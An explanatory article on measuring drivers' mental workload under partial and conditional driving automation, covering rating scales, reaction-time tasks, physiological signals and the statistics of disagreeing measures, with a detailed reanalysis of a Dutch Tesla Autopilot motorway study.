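# Self-reported workload and objective measures of cognitive state in automated vehicles: where they disagree and why

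## Mental workload and how it is measured in a driver

People who supervise a car that steers and brakes for itself may report an easier drive than when they drive themselves, but a different measure of their mental workload on the same trip may show no reduction.

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers ask drivers to rate it, time their reactions to a small extra task, or record signals from the heart, lungs, skin, eyes and brain. Workload matters because drivers miss things when they have too much to do and become less alert when they have too little, and a car that takes over part of the driving can cause either problem.

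### What the driver still has to do

Carmakers and researchers sort automation into six levels, from 0 (warnings and momentary help at most) to 5 (the car drives itself in all conditions). The scale comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document from the engineers' association SAE International that is usually cited by its number, J3016. A lane-departure alarm does not count as automation on this scale, because it does none of the driving and doesn't change the driver's job.

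At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. The driver must still supervise constantly, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, according to SAE's chart of the levels (2022). Under the table of duties in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's guide, the driver must take over the whole driving task immediately when the need arises. The car does not have to warn the driver first.

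*Automated driving reduces perceived workload, but monitoring causes higher cognitive load* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2019) reports a study on Dutch motorways in which practised users rated automated driving as easier while their reactions slowed. The briefing for its drivers, who used a Tesla Model S, shows what supervising involves. They were told to look out for faint lane markings, lines that the car would have to cross, situations that needed very strong braking or steering, and other traffic behaving oddly. They were also told to look out for moments when the car did something they would not do, or failed to do something they would. To follow that last instruction, a driver no longer has to carry out each action but still has to decide what to do next, much as in manual driving, and then compare the car's choice with that decision.

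At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions. The driver may text, read or watch a film but must take over on request, usually after a sound or a visual alert. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) notes that the handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver gets some time to prepare. Kanakapura Sriranga, Lu and Birrell (2023), in *A Systematic Review of In-Vehicle Physiological Indices and Sensor Technology*, divide the driver's response into noticing the request, working out what the situation calls for, and choosing an action. Between requests, most of a Level 3 driver's workload comes from whatever else they are doing, whereas a Level 2 driver's comes mainly from monitoring the driving.

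### Workload, and what it is easily confused with

Stapel and colleagues follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's capacity model and describe workload as a ratio:

workload = demands of the task ÷ mental resources available to meet them

Mental workload can be expressed as the share of a driver's available capacity that a task takes up. If a busy motorway junction demands 60 imaginary units from a driver who has 100 to give, the workload is 60 per cent. If the same driver is tired and has only 80 to give, the workload rises to 75 per cent. Researchers dispute whether one number can represent workload, and *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* (Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues, 2022) treats it as several mental responses that need not change together. The ratio is still useful because it separates workload from four related concepts that are often confused in everyday speech.

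Demand, the numerator of the ratio, depends on the road, the traffic and the driver's goals. Stapel and colleagues chose two stretches of Dutch motorway for high and low demand: the eastern ring road of Amsterdam, with 10 to 13 slip roads depending on direction, and a straight two-lane road through open country with no slip roads between its two towns. A novice and a veteran on the ring road meet the same traffic, but the veteran has a lower workload because he or she steers and keeps distance almost automatically. *Mental workload and driving* (Paxion, Galy and Berthelon, 2014) describes how practice shifts a driver from slow, deliberate control to fast, automatic control.

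Effort is what the driver puts in. A driver concentrating in fog makes an effort to meet a demand. A driver fighting to stay awake on an empty motorway at night also makes an effort, although there is almost no demand.

Arousal is how activated the body is. After another car cuts in sharply, a driver's heart may pound for a minute even though driving is easy again. *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving* (Lohani, Payne and Strayer, 2019) places drivers on a spectrum from passive, low-arousal states, through a state of best performance, to an over-active state. Workload moves drivers along this spectrum, but so do stress and drowsiness.

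Fatigue is a decline in the driver's capacity, the denominator of the workload ratio. Four hours into a trip, workload can therefore be higher than at the start even if the road is no harder to drive.

These distinctions matter most when demand is very low. In the usual model, which Stapel and colleagues take from the Dutch psychologist Dick de Waard, the relationship between demand and workload is U-shaped. Workload is high when demand is high, low in a comfortable middle range, and can rise again when the task is so monotonous that the driver has to work at staying alert. Researchers call this low end underload, meaning demand so slight that alertness and performance suffer. A related term, the vigilance decrement, is the decline in a person's ability to detect signals over a long period of watching for them. Paxion and colleagues apply the model to ordinary roads, where long, monotonous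 motorways and crowded town streets can both overload a driver, for opposite reasons. Supervising a car that seldom makes a mistake is more like driving on the monotonous motorway.

### Asking the driver

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask drivers to rate it on a numbered scale. Some researchers ask a single question during the drive. Others use the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a 15-centimetre line with labels from "absolutely no effort" to "extreme effort", on which the driver makes one mark.

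By far the best-known instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which the American space agency developed for aviation. Its origins are in Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, who collected ratings from 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. An earlier version had nine scales. Users found that too many, and some of the nine turned out to be redundant or irrelevant, so the developers cut and merged them into six:

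- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding and looking the task required;
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it required;
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt;
- performance: how well the person thinks he or she did, on a scale that runs from success at the low end to failure at the high end;
- effort: how hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to reach that performance;
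- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt, as against relaxed and content.

The person rates each scale by marking a line divided into 20 equal intervals, which gives a number from 0 to 100. The original procedure also weights these ratings. For each of the 15 possible pairs of the six scales, the person picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. Following NASA's manual, the researcher then multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15, the sum of the weights.

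Here is the calculation for an invented driver who has just supervised a Level 2 car for half an hour.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 50 | 4 | 200 |
| Frustration | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Sum | 210 | 15 | 700 |

The weighted score is 700 ÷ 15, or about 47. The raw TLX, which is the plain average of the six ratings, is 210 ÷ 6, or 35. The raw score is lower here because it gives physical demand and time pressure, which this driver rated low and did not think important, the same one-sixth weight as mental demand.

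The weights exist because people mean different things by workload, such as time pressure or frustration. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reports that tailoring the score to each rater made it more sensitive and reduced the spread between raters. Yet *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that researchers often leave the weighting out. Hart found 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and she advised that "you can take your pick." Stapel and colleagues used the raw version to keep the questionnaire after each drive short. Two studies that report a "NASA-TLX score" may therefore have calculated different things, though comparisons within one study are safe if the method stays the same.

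The Driving Activity Load Index is a version for drivers that keeps the six-part format but replaces most of the scales with ones more specific to driving: attention, visual demand, auditory demand, time pressure, interference from other tasks, and stress. Whichever scale they use, researchers read a higher rating as higher workload.

### Timing the driver

In manual driving, researchers can estimate workload from the driving itself, on the reasoning that drivers with less spare mental capacity steer less steadily. The most common measure is the standard deviation of lateral position, which is how much the car wanders within its lane. Another is how much the steering wheel moves. Paxion and colleagues cite an experiment in which both increased when people answered a phone while driving.

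Lane position, speed and following distance don't reveal a driver's workload when a Level 2 system controls them, because the system would drive the same way whether the driver was attentive or lost in thought. The driver still has to watch and judge, but neither affects how the car moves until something goes wrong. Researchers therefore give the driver a second, very small task and measure performance on it instead.

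The standard choice is the detection response task (DRT), in which the driver presses a button, usually strapped to a finger, as soon as he or she notices a light, a vibration or a tone. ISO (2016) set out the details in ISO 17488. The time from one signal to the next varies at random between 3 and 5 seconds, so that the driver cannot fall into a rhythm. Each signal stops when the driver presses the button, or after one second. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal starts. An earlier press is premature, since a person cannot perceive and respond to a signal that quickly, and a signal with no response by the upper limit is a miss. A five-minute test has about 75 signals, from which the researcher calculates the average response time and the hit rate, the share of signals that drew a valid response.

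The DRT is based on the assumption that driving and pressing the button draw on the same limited supply of mental resources. When the main task demands more, less is left for the button, and the driver presses it later or not at all. A researcher therefore runs the DRT once in a baseline condition and once with the task in question, and counts slower responses and more misses as higher load. Stapel and colleagues cite two figures for people driving manually. Counting backwards from a three-digit number added 125 milliseconds to the response time, and a memory task in which people hear a string of digits and keep repeating the one before last added 232 milliseconds.

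For this to work, the button task must compete with the main task only for thought, as far as possible. A driver looking in the mirror may miss a light on the dashboard for reasons unrelated to load. The standard therefore has three versions: a light fixed in the forward view, a light on a head-mounted stalk, which stays in sight wherever the driver looks, and a small vibrating device on the body. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, argue for a fourth, a tone, which is not in the standard. In trials without any extra task, people responded to tones faster than to vibrations, and to vibrations faster than to lights, so response times from different versions are not interchangeable. A tone or a vibration suits a supervising driver because the driver's eyes are already busy.

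ISO wrote its DRT standard to assess secondary tasks, such as using the media player or talking on the phone. The standard does not apply to the moment-to-moment demands of controlling the car, though ISO allows that researchers may adapt the method to measure them. A study that uses the DRT to compare manual driving with supervised automation adapts the method in this way.

The DRT is easily confused with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people also press a button in response to irregular signals, but for ten minutes and with no other task. *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment* describes the purpose of the vigilance task as measuring lapses in sustained attention, for instance from drowsiness. Slow responses in that task suggest sleepiness, whereas researchers interpret slow responses in the DRT as a sign of high workload.

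### Recording the body

Signals from the body can be recorded continuously without the driver doing anything extra. Most of them reflect the activity of the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch calms it.

Heart rate normally rises with workload and falls with drowsiness. Lohani and colleagues cite simulator and road experiments in which it rose step by step as a spoken task got harder.

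RMSSD (root mean square of successive differences) measures how much the time between heartbeats varies from one beat to the next. For four successive intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40. Their squares average about 1,367, and the square root of that average gives an RMSSD of about 37 milliseconds. Researchers usually interpret a fall in RMSSD as higher load, and a rise as relaxation, drowsiness or disengagement.

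Skin conductance depends on the sweat glands, which the sympathetic nervous system controls. Two electrodes pass a tiny current through the skin, which conducts it better as workload or stress rises, with a lag of one to three seconds.

Breathing rate also responds to mental and emotional demands, as Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues note, and researchers usually interpret faster breathing as a sign of higher load. They often record breathing and heartbeat together because the two are linked.

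Pupils widen when people think hard. In a classic experiment, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty found that people's pupils widened with each further word they had to hold in memory and narrowed as they recalled the words one by one. A drowsy driver's pupils tend to be smaller and less steady in size.

Electrodes on the scalp record brain rhythms. Higher load normally brings more theta activity (waves of about 4 to 7 cycles a second) and less alpha activity (about 8 to 12). More alpha is the usual sign of drowsiness or of attention turning away from the task.

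The P3a is recorded from the same electrodes, but it occurs in response to an event, typically an unexpected sound. The experimenter averages the brain's response over many such sounds to cancel out unrelated activity, then uses the size of the P3a wave as an index of the attention left over from the main task. A smaller wave is taken to mean that less attention was free. This method also estimates spare capacity, but the driver doesn't have to press a button.

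Blood-flow imaging shines near-infrared light through the skull and measures the light that returns. Blood absorbs this light differently when it carries oxygen, so the device can track changes in blood oxygen in the outer few centimetres of the brain. More oxygen-carrying blood at the front of the brain normally indicates higher load, and less is a sign of fatigue.

None of these signals has a fixed value that separates a busy driver from an idle one, because people differ too much. Lohani and colleagues recommend measuring each person's change from their own baseline. For ratings, Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were still a long way from a "redline" on the NASA-TLX, a score above which workload is too high whatever the task. A heart rate of 72 or a raw TLX of 35 therefore means little by itself. Researchers compare the same driver, or similar groups of drivers, in two conditions, such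 as manual driving and supervised automation on the same road, and check whether each measure rises or falls.

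## When two workload measures count as disagreeing

From one driving condition to another, a workload measure can rise, fall or stay the same, whatever another measure does. The human-factors researchers Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews sorted the possible combinations into three kinds in *Workload and Performance: Associations, Insensitivities, and Dissociations* (2019).

### Association, insensitivity and dissociation

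Two measures show an association when they change in the same direction. For example, a driver who takes a phone call on a busy ring road rates the drive as harder and presses the DRT button later, and both changes indicate higher load.

Two workload measures show an insensitivity when one changes and the other does not. For example, a driver switches on a Level 2 system on an open stretch of motorway, and the self-reported workload rating drops from 45 to 30 while heart rate stays at 72 beats per minute.

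Two workload measures dissociate when they change in opposite directions. On that same open stretch, the driver's workload rating drops, but the average DRT response slows from 500 to 560 milliseconds, which usually indicates higher load.

Whether two measures agree depends on the change in load that each one indicates. RMSSD normally falls as load rises, so a rising rating with a falling RMSSD is an association, even though the numbers move in opposite directions. The label therefore depends on how a researcher interprets each measure. A drop in the rating conflicts with the driver's slower presses if the researcher takes the slower presses as a sign of higher load, but not if they came from drowsiness.

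Hancock and Matthews devised the scheme for the relation between workload and performance, where an insensitivity is often normal. A driver in fog can keep the car steady in its lane by concentrating harder, so the rating rises and lane position does not change, even though neither measure is faulty. For this reason, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, treat performance on the main task as a consequence of workload that follows it closely only when the task is moderately hard. They expect closer agreement among ratings, body signals and secondary tasks such as the DRT, because researchers use all of these to measure workload itself. The same three labels apply to any pair of these measures, but a dissociation between two of them is harder to explain than one between workload and lane keeping.

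Ratings, performance and body signals can each rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 possible outcomes. *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, a US Army report (Vogl, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), reproduces the cube in which Hancock and Matthews arranged them. All three measures rise together in one outcome and fall together in another, and 12 outcomes contain at least one pair moving in opposite directions. These counts don't measure how often each pattern occurs.

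Not everyone uses these terms this strictly. Vogl and colleagues call any disagreement a dissociation. Matthews and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term for a conflict between two workload measures, and others use it for a missing link between workload and performance. When a paper reports a dissociation, readers therefore have to check whether the second measure changed in the opposite direction or did not change.

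Whether two measures count as disagreeing can also depend on the time window. A questionnaire after a half-hour drive gives one rating for the whole drive, while a DRT running throughout gives about 450 responses. A driver might press the button faster than in manual driving for the first ten minutes and more slowly for the last ten. If the driver then rated the workload as low, the early responses would show an association with that rating and the late ones a dissociation.

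### Group averages and individual drivers

Studies often merge two questions about agreement. The first is whether the average rating and the average response time move the same way when drivers change from manual to automated driving. The second is whether the drivers who give high ratings also react slowly. Matthews and colleagues expect measures of the same thing to respond alike to a change in demand and to correlate, both across people and within one person over time.

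An invented table with eight drivers shows that either kind of agreement can occur without the other.

| Driver | Rating, manual | Rating, automated | Response time, manual (ms) | Response time, automated (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 400 | 300 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 500 | 400 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 400 | 300 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 500 | 400 |
| Average, A to D | 50 | 30 | 450 | 350 |
| E | 35 | 15 | 420 | 520 |
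| F | 45 | 25 | 440 | 540 |
| G | 55 | 35 | 460 | 560 |
| H | 65 | 45 | 480 | 580 |
| Average, E to H | 50 | 30 | 450 | 550 |

Drivers A to D all find automated driving easier and all react faster in it, so the averages show an association. But within each condition the correlation between rating and response time is exactly zero, so a driver's rating does not predict how fast that driver reacts. In manual driving, for example, B and C gave very different ratings, and the one with the lower rating reacted more slowly.

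Drivers E to H all give lower ratings and react more slowly under automation, which is a dissociation. Yet within each condition, drivers who give higher ratings react more slowly, with a correlation of 1.

Combining both conditions in one calculation mixes the two questions. The eight pairs of numbers from drivers A to D correlate at 0.5, although the correlation is zero within both manual driving and automated driving. The eight pairs from drivers E to H correlate at about −0.3.

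In a study from outside driving, *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding* (Naeem, 2026), thirty students each attended three half-hour lectures in the same room, with 30, 60 and 100 people present. Over all 90 observations, NASA-TLX scores correlated at −0.74 with RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, so higher workload ratings went with lower variability, the pattern associated with higher load. Correlations in other studies are typically 0.10 to 0.30 in size. Naeem attributes the stronger result mainly to the large, deliberate differences between the three conditions and warns against treating heart rhythm as a substitute for ratings.

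Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, describe another problem with pooling. In a study of ten people, a correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant. If researchers count each person twice, before and after a treatment, the threshold appears to drop to 0.44, even though the sample is still ten people. Makin and Orban de Xivry suggest calculating the correlation separately for each occasion, or using a statistical model that separates differences between people from changes within them.

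Two workload measures can be almost uncorrelated across individuals, even in a large sample. Matthews and colleagues list a simulator study in which 173 people drove under fatiguing conditions. Their overall NASA-TLX scores correlated at 0.00 with how much the car wandered in its lane and at 0.02 with how fast they responded to a hazard. With that many drivers, a true correlation much above 0.15 would probably have shown up. The result doesn't show whether average ratings and average lane keeping would both change on a harder road.

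### Testing whether two changes differ

A typical report of disagreement is that workload ratings fell significantly under automation but heart rate did not. This result does not establish that heart rate is insensitive to workload.

Ratings and heart rate have different units, so researchers first convert each change into a standardised mean change, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation. Suppose ratings changed by −0.5 and heart rate by −0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of who happened to be in the sample. By convention, a change is significant when it is at least about twice its standard error, so here only the change in ratings is significant.

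- Ratings: −0.5 ÷ 0.2 = −2.5, which is significant (p ≈ 0.01).
- Heart rate: −0.2 ÷ 0.2 = −1, which is not (p ≈ 0.32).
- The gap between them: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Its standard error, if the two errors are independent, is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, and 0.3 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 1.1, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.29).

The proportions match an example in Gelman and Stern (2006), *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, which has estimates of 25 and 10 with standard errors of 10. In the driving version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for heart rate runs from about −0.6 to +0.2. This interval includes −0.5, so heart rate may have fallen as much as the ratings did. It also includes zero, so the study has not shown that the two measures agree either.

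One measure often shows a significant change while the other does not, even when both have truly changed by the same amount. If a study has an even chance of detecting each change and the errors are independent, exactly one of the two tests will succeed in half of all studies (2 × 0.5 × 0.5). *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* reports that in medical trials, inferring a difference between two treatments because only one shows a significant change can produce a false difference 50 per cent of the time, rather than the nominal 5 per cent.

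Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without testing the difference itself. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 articles from leading journals for *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*. Researchers could have made this mistake in 157 of the articles, and they made it in 79. In about a third of those 79, the difference would clearly have been significant if tested. Two measures may therefore really differ when only one shows a significant effect, but that pattern alone doesn't prove that they do.

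The right test is of the difference between the differences, and in driving studies it has a complication. The ratings and the heart rates usually come from the same people, so their errors are not independent. The standard error of the gap is then:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors, and r is the correlation between the drivers' changes on the two measures. If drivers whose ratings fall most also tend to show the largest falls in heart rate, r is positive and the standard error of the gap shrinks. With r = 0.5, it drops from 0.28 to 0.20, and a gap of 0.3 is still not significant. The gap becomes significant only when r exceeds about 0.7. If r is negative, the standard error grows.

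Error bars drawn separately for each measure leave out this correlation, so they cannot show whether the two changes differ. A researcher can check this directly by calculating both standardised changes for each driver, subtracting one from the other, and testing whether the average difference is zero.

### How noise weakens a correlation

Individual agreement has its own trap, because random error in either measure pulls the correlation towards zero. The amount depends on reliability, the share of the variation between people in a measure that reflects stable differences between them. Researchers often estimate it by testing the same people twice and correlating the results. A reliability of 1 means no random error, and a reliability of 0 means nothing else. The attenuation formula is:

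observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose drivers' true ratings and true response times correlate at 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.7 for the rating and 0.6 for the response time. The product of the reliabilities is 0.42 and its square root is about 0.65, so the study will on average find a correlation of 0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.39. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.65.

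Researchers can solve the formula for the true correlation to estimate it, but this assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. They may be related if, for example, a bad night's sleep raises a driver's workload rating and slows the same driver's reactions on the day of the test. The observed correlation would then overstate how closely the two measures agree on other days.

The change in a measure between two conditions is usually less reliable than the two scores used to calculate it. If response times have a reliability of 0.8 in each condition and correlate at 0.6 between manual and automated driving, the reliability of the change is (0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, assuming equal spread in both conditions. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the stable differences between drivers but keeps the error from both scores.

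This helps to explain why a task can produce a dependable average effect and still be poor at telling people apart, a pattern that Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) call the reliability paradox. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down, so the average effect is easy to demonstrate, but people who slow down by similar amounts are hard to rank. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* lists 12 publications in which Stroop scores correlated at between −0.05 and 0.23 with scores on the flanker task, another standard test of ignoring distraction.

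Measurement noise doesn't always fully explain why two measures correlate weakly. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* compares two effects of the same kind of distraction, slower answers and more errors. Correcting for retest reliabilities of 0.46 to 0.66 raises a correlation of about 0.3 only to about 0.5. Matthews and colleagues likewise doubt that better instruments would make workload measures interchangeable.

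Random error can also make a measure look less sensitive than it is when group averages are compared, because it widens the spread of scores and so shrinks the standardised change. If two measures both truly change by 0.5 standard deviations, and their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the observed changes divided by the observed spread between drivers will be about 0.45 and 0.32. The noisier measure then looks less responsive to automation.

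### What small samples add

Small samples make both kinds of agreement hard to judge. When researchers standardise by the spread of the changes, a sample of about 25 drivers gives a standard error of 0.2, as in the example of ratings and heart rate. If the errors are independent, an observed gap of 0.3 between two measures is significant only with about 85 drivers, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size requires about 175.

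Correlations have the same problem. With 20 drivers, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. In the earlier example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.39, so only about four studies in ten would find a significant link between ratings and reactions. Those studies would all overstate the 0.39, because their correlations would have to be about 0.44 or higher.

Chance can also produce a strong correlation where none exists. In simulations by Makin and Orban de Xivry, significant correlations between two unrelated variables were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 in size with 15 people, and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. When they added one extreme point to 19 uncorrelated points, the correlation rose as they moved that point further out. In a study of 20 drivers, one person who found the drive exhausting and often missed the button could have the same effect.

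## Lower ratings with slower reactions

Few studies can show ratings and reactions moving in opposite directions. Of the 41 studies comparing manual with Level 2 driving that Vasta and Biondi (2025) tabulated in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, only two pair a workload questionnaire with a DRT. One is the Dutch motorway experiment of Stapel and colleagues, which found that ratings fell and reaction times rose with automation. The researchers had predicted that automation would lower workload on both measures. With only sixteen drivers, the experiment cannot settle much, but its published figures are detailed enough to show where the disagreement comes from.

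### The Dutch motorway experiment

Stapel and colleagues recruited eight Tesla owners through the Dutch and Belgian section of an online Tesla forum. Seven of them used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, every day, and the eighth had driven 10,000 kilometres with it. The other eight drivers came from a university mailing list and a list of people interested in such research. They had never driven with automation, and the researchers excluded anyone who used adaptive cruise control. The two groups were alike in age and years of driving, but the owners had driven further in the past year, averaging 26,500 kilometres against 15,000.

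Everyone drove the same rented Model S in March 2017, outside rush hours. After a practice drive, each person did four test drives in random order, one by hand and one with Autopilot on each of two roads, the busy Amsterdam ring road and the quiet road through open country. Traffic density was about 14 vehicles per kilometre on the ring road and 8 or 9 on the quiet road, where most drives were behind a lorry doing about 85 kilometres an hour.

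Each test drive lasted ten minutes. Drivers only drove for the first five minutes, then also did a DRT with about 72 tones for the last five, under instructions to keep their attention on the road. They wore an optical heart sensor on one finger and completed a raw TLX for each drive. The TLX rating therefore covered the whole drive, while the reaction times covered only the second half.

Stapel and colleagues discarded tones that came during lane changes, in traffic slower than 75 kilometres an hour, or while Autopilot was on when it should have been off, or the reverse. This removed 10.4 per cent of the tones, nearly all of them from the busy road. Drivers reacted about 250 milliseconds more slowly during a lane change, so a few extra lane changes in one condition could have looked like an effect of automation. Talking slowed drivers by a similar amount, but Stapel and colleagues kept those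 tones because conversation is a normal part of driving. Excluding the tones heard while talking did not change the trends.

### What the drivers reported and how fast they reacted

The table gives average raw TLX scores out of 100 and average reaction times in milliseconds.

| Group and road | Rating, manual | Rating, automated | Change | Reaction, manual | Reaction, automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
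| Owners, busy road | 48.3 | 24.3 | −24.0 | 491 | 548 | +57 |
| Owners, quiet road | 32.0 | 10.2 | −21.8 | 386 | 379 | −7 |
| Novices, busy road | 42.6 | 42.9 | +0.3 | 460 | 532 | +72 |
| Novices, quiet road | 29.6 | 24.7 | −4.9 | 420 | 451 | +31 |

Across both groups and both roads, ratings were 12.6 points lower with automation (p = 0.011) and reactions were 38 milliseconds slower (p = 0.006). Because both changes are significant and in opposite directions, the difference between them is also significant. The usual objection to comparing a significant result with a non-significant one therefore does not apply to these overall averages.

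The slowing is modest. Stapel and colleagues cite a figure from the ISO standard that manual driving adds about 52 milliseconds to reaction time compared with not driving. The share of missed tones did not change significantly with automation (p = 0.50), but with 72 tones each miss changes the share by 1.4 percentage points, so small differences in attention would be hard to detect.

The two measures agreed on the difference between the roads. On the busy road, ratings were 15.4 points higher and reactions 99 milliseconds slower, and both differences were significant. Because both measures responded to an undisputed increase in demand, their disagreement about automation is hard to attribute to a faulty questionnaire or a faulty button task.

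The heart recordings don't help resolve the disagreement between ratings and reactions. Neither heart rate nor two measures of its variability differed between manual and automated driving, or between the busy and the quiet road. Since the roads clearly differed in demand, the recordings were probably too noisy to show any difference. The finger sensor produced errors whenever drivers changed their grip on the wheel.

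### Where the opposite movement comes from

In the table, only owners on the busy road show a clear dissociation, halving their ratings but reacting 57 milliseconds more slowly. On the quiet road, they cut their ratings by two-thirds while their reaction times stayed within 7 milliseconds, which is an insensitivity. Novices on the busy road showed the reverse insensitivity, with the largest slowing in the table and no change in rating. On the quiet road, novices' ratings fell while their reactions slowed, but the drop in rating was small.

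The interactions test whether these rows truly differ, that is, whether the effect of automation changes with the road or with the driver's experience.

| Test | p for ratings | p for reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Automation × experience | 0.030 | 0.275 |
| Automation × road | 0.682 | 0.065 |
| Automation × road × experience | 0.309 | 0.649 |

The drop in ratings differed significantly between the groups. Owners rated automated driving 22.9 points lower than manual driving, while the novices' drop of 2.3 points could easily be chance (p = 0.70). Reaction times showed no significant interaction. They slowed by 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one, but that difference falls just short of significance. The standard error of the quiet-road estimate is 16 milliseconds, so the true effect there could be anything from a speed-up of about 20 milliseconds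 to a slowing of nearly 50. The averages fit the labels of insensitivity on the quiet road and dissociation on the busy one, but the true slowing could be the same on both.

Reactions could also have sped up only so much. If manual driving slows the button press by about 52 milliseconds, a system that removed half of that load would speed it up by about 26. With six owners in the reaction-time analysis, a gain of that size could easily go undetected. The owners' unchanged reactions on the quiet road are therefore compatible with a real, moderate drop in workload, in which case the two measures would disagree much less.

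Owners accounted for nearly all of the drop in workload ratings, but novices accounted for about two-thirds of the slowing in reactions. Averaged over the two roads, owners slowed by 25 milliseconds and novices by about 50. The title of the 2019 paper combines the two findings, but the evidence for slower reactions is weaker among owners, the only group that perceived a reduction in workload.

Missing data add to the uncertainty. The reaction-time analysis kept six owners and the ratings analysis kept seven, each with eight novices, so the owners' two averages do not come from exactly the same people. In groups this small, one unusual driver can also shift the average noticeably. One of the eight owners was the study's safety instructor, who had watched eight other participants before driving. Another left adaptive cruise control on for half of the manual drive on the quiet road, and a third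 sometimes overtook lorries there against instructions.

Stapel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A safety instructor sat beside the driver, experimenters rode along, and drivers were repeatedly told to pay attention to the road, so the results describe automation as the manufacturer intends people to use it. Someone alone in the car might watch less carefully and react differently. The owners came from a forum whose members discuss the car's abilities and limits, and goodwill towards the car could have lowered their ratings. Because the eye tracker failed, only two drivers have complete recordings, and there is no way to check whether the owners watched the road as closely as the novices did.

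Stapel and colleagues conclude that drivers underestimate the work of monitoring. They considered whether reactions slowed instead because drivers had too little to do, but rejected this explanation partly because drivers did not report being sleepier with automation.

### The same drives, reported two years earlier

*Driver Behavior and Workload in an On-road Automated Vehicle* (Stapel, Mullakkal-Babu and Happee, 2017), an earlier conference paper on this experiment, reported the same ratings but reached a different conclusion about reaction times. It stated that the DRT "did not reveal an effect of automation use" and that attentive monitoring may demand about as much attention as manual driving. The 2019 paper used the same drives as evidence that monitoring demands more.

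The average slowing barely changed between the two analyses.

| Change in reaction time with automation (ms) | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | +41 | +57 |
| Owners, quiet road | +8 | −7 |
| Novices, busy road | +79 | +72 |
| Novices, quiet road | +36 | +31 |
| Average of the four | +41 | +38 |

The 2017 and 2019 findings of Stapel and colleagues differ mainly because of the tests used. In 2017, they first ran a combined test of reaction times and misses, which showed a significant effect of automation (p = 0.019). They then tested each of the four combinations of driver experience and road separately, with six or eight drivers in each, and only novices on the busy road slowed significantly (p = 0.011). They based their conclusion on the other three combinations. In 2019, they reported a significant effect of automation on reaction time across all 14 drivers. The 2019 test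 is better for judging whether automation slows reactions in general, because reactions slowed in all four combinations in 2017, but each sample was too small to test the effect reliably on its own.

The second change was to remove lane changes and other disturbances, which the 2017 analysis had kept as part of normal driving. This raised the slowing on the busy road from about 60 milliseconds to 64 and lowered it on the quiet road from about 22 to 13. The difference between the roads therefore grew, and the idea that the dissociation occurs only in heavy traffic depends on that difference.

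Removing tones can't explain every difference. In the manual drives on the quiet road, Stapel and colleagues discarded only 0.5 per cent of the tones, yet the owners' average reaction time rose from 372 to 386 milliseconds and their misses from 0.23 to 1.65 per cent. Dropping so few tones cannot cause changes that large, so the scoring of the responses must have changed in some other way as well. For the same group on the same road, the effect of automation changed from 8 milliseconds slower to 7 milliseconds faster. Neither figure is reliable enough to show whether automation slowed or sped up the owners' reactions there.

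The two accounts also differ on when drivers filled in the questionnaire. According to the 2017 report, they rated all the drives together back at the starting point, while according to the 2019 paper, they rated each drive right after it. If the 2017 report is right, drivers compared the four drives from memory, and any general opinion of Autopilot could have influenced their answers more.

### More errors on a visual side task

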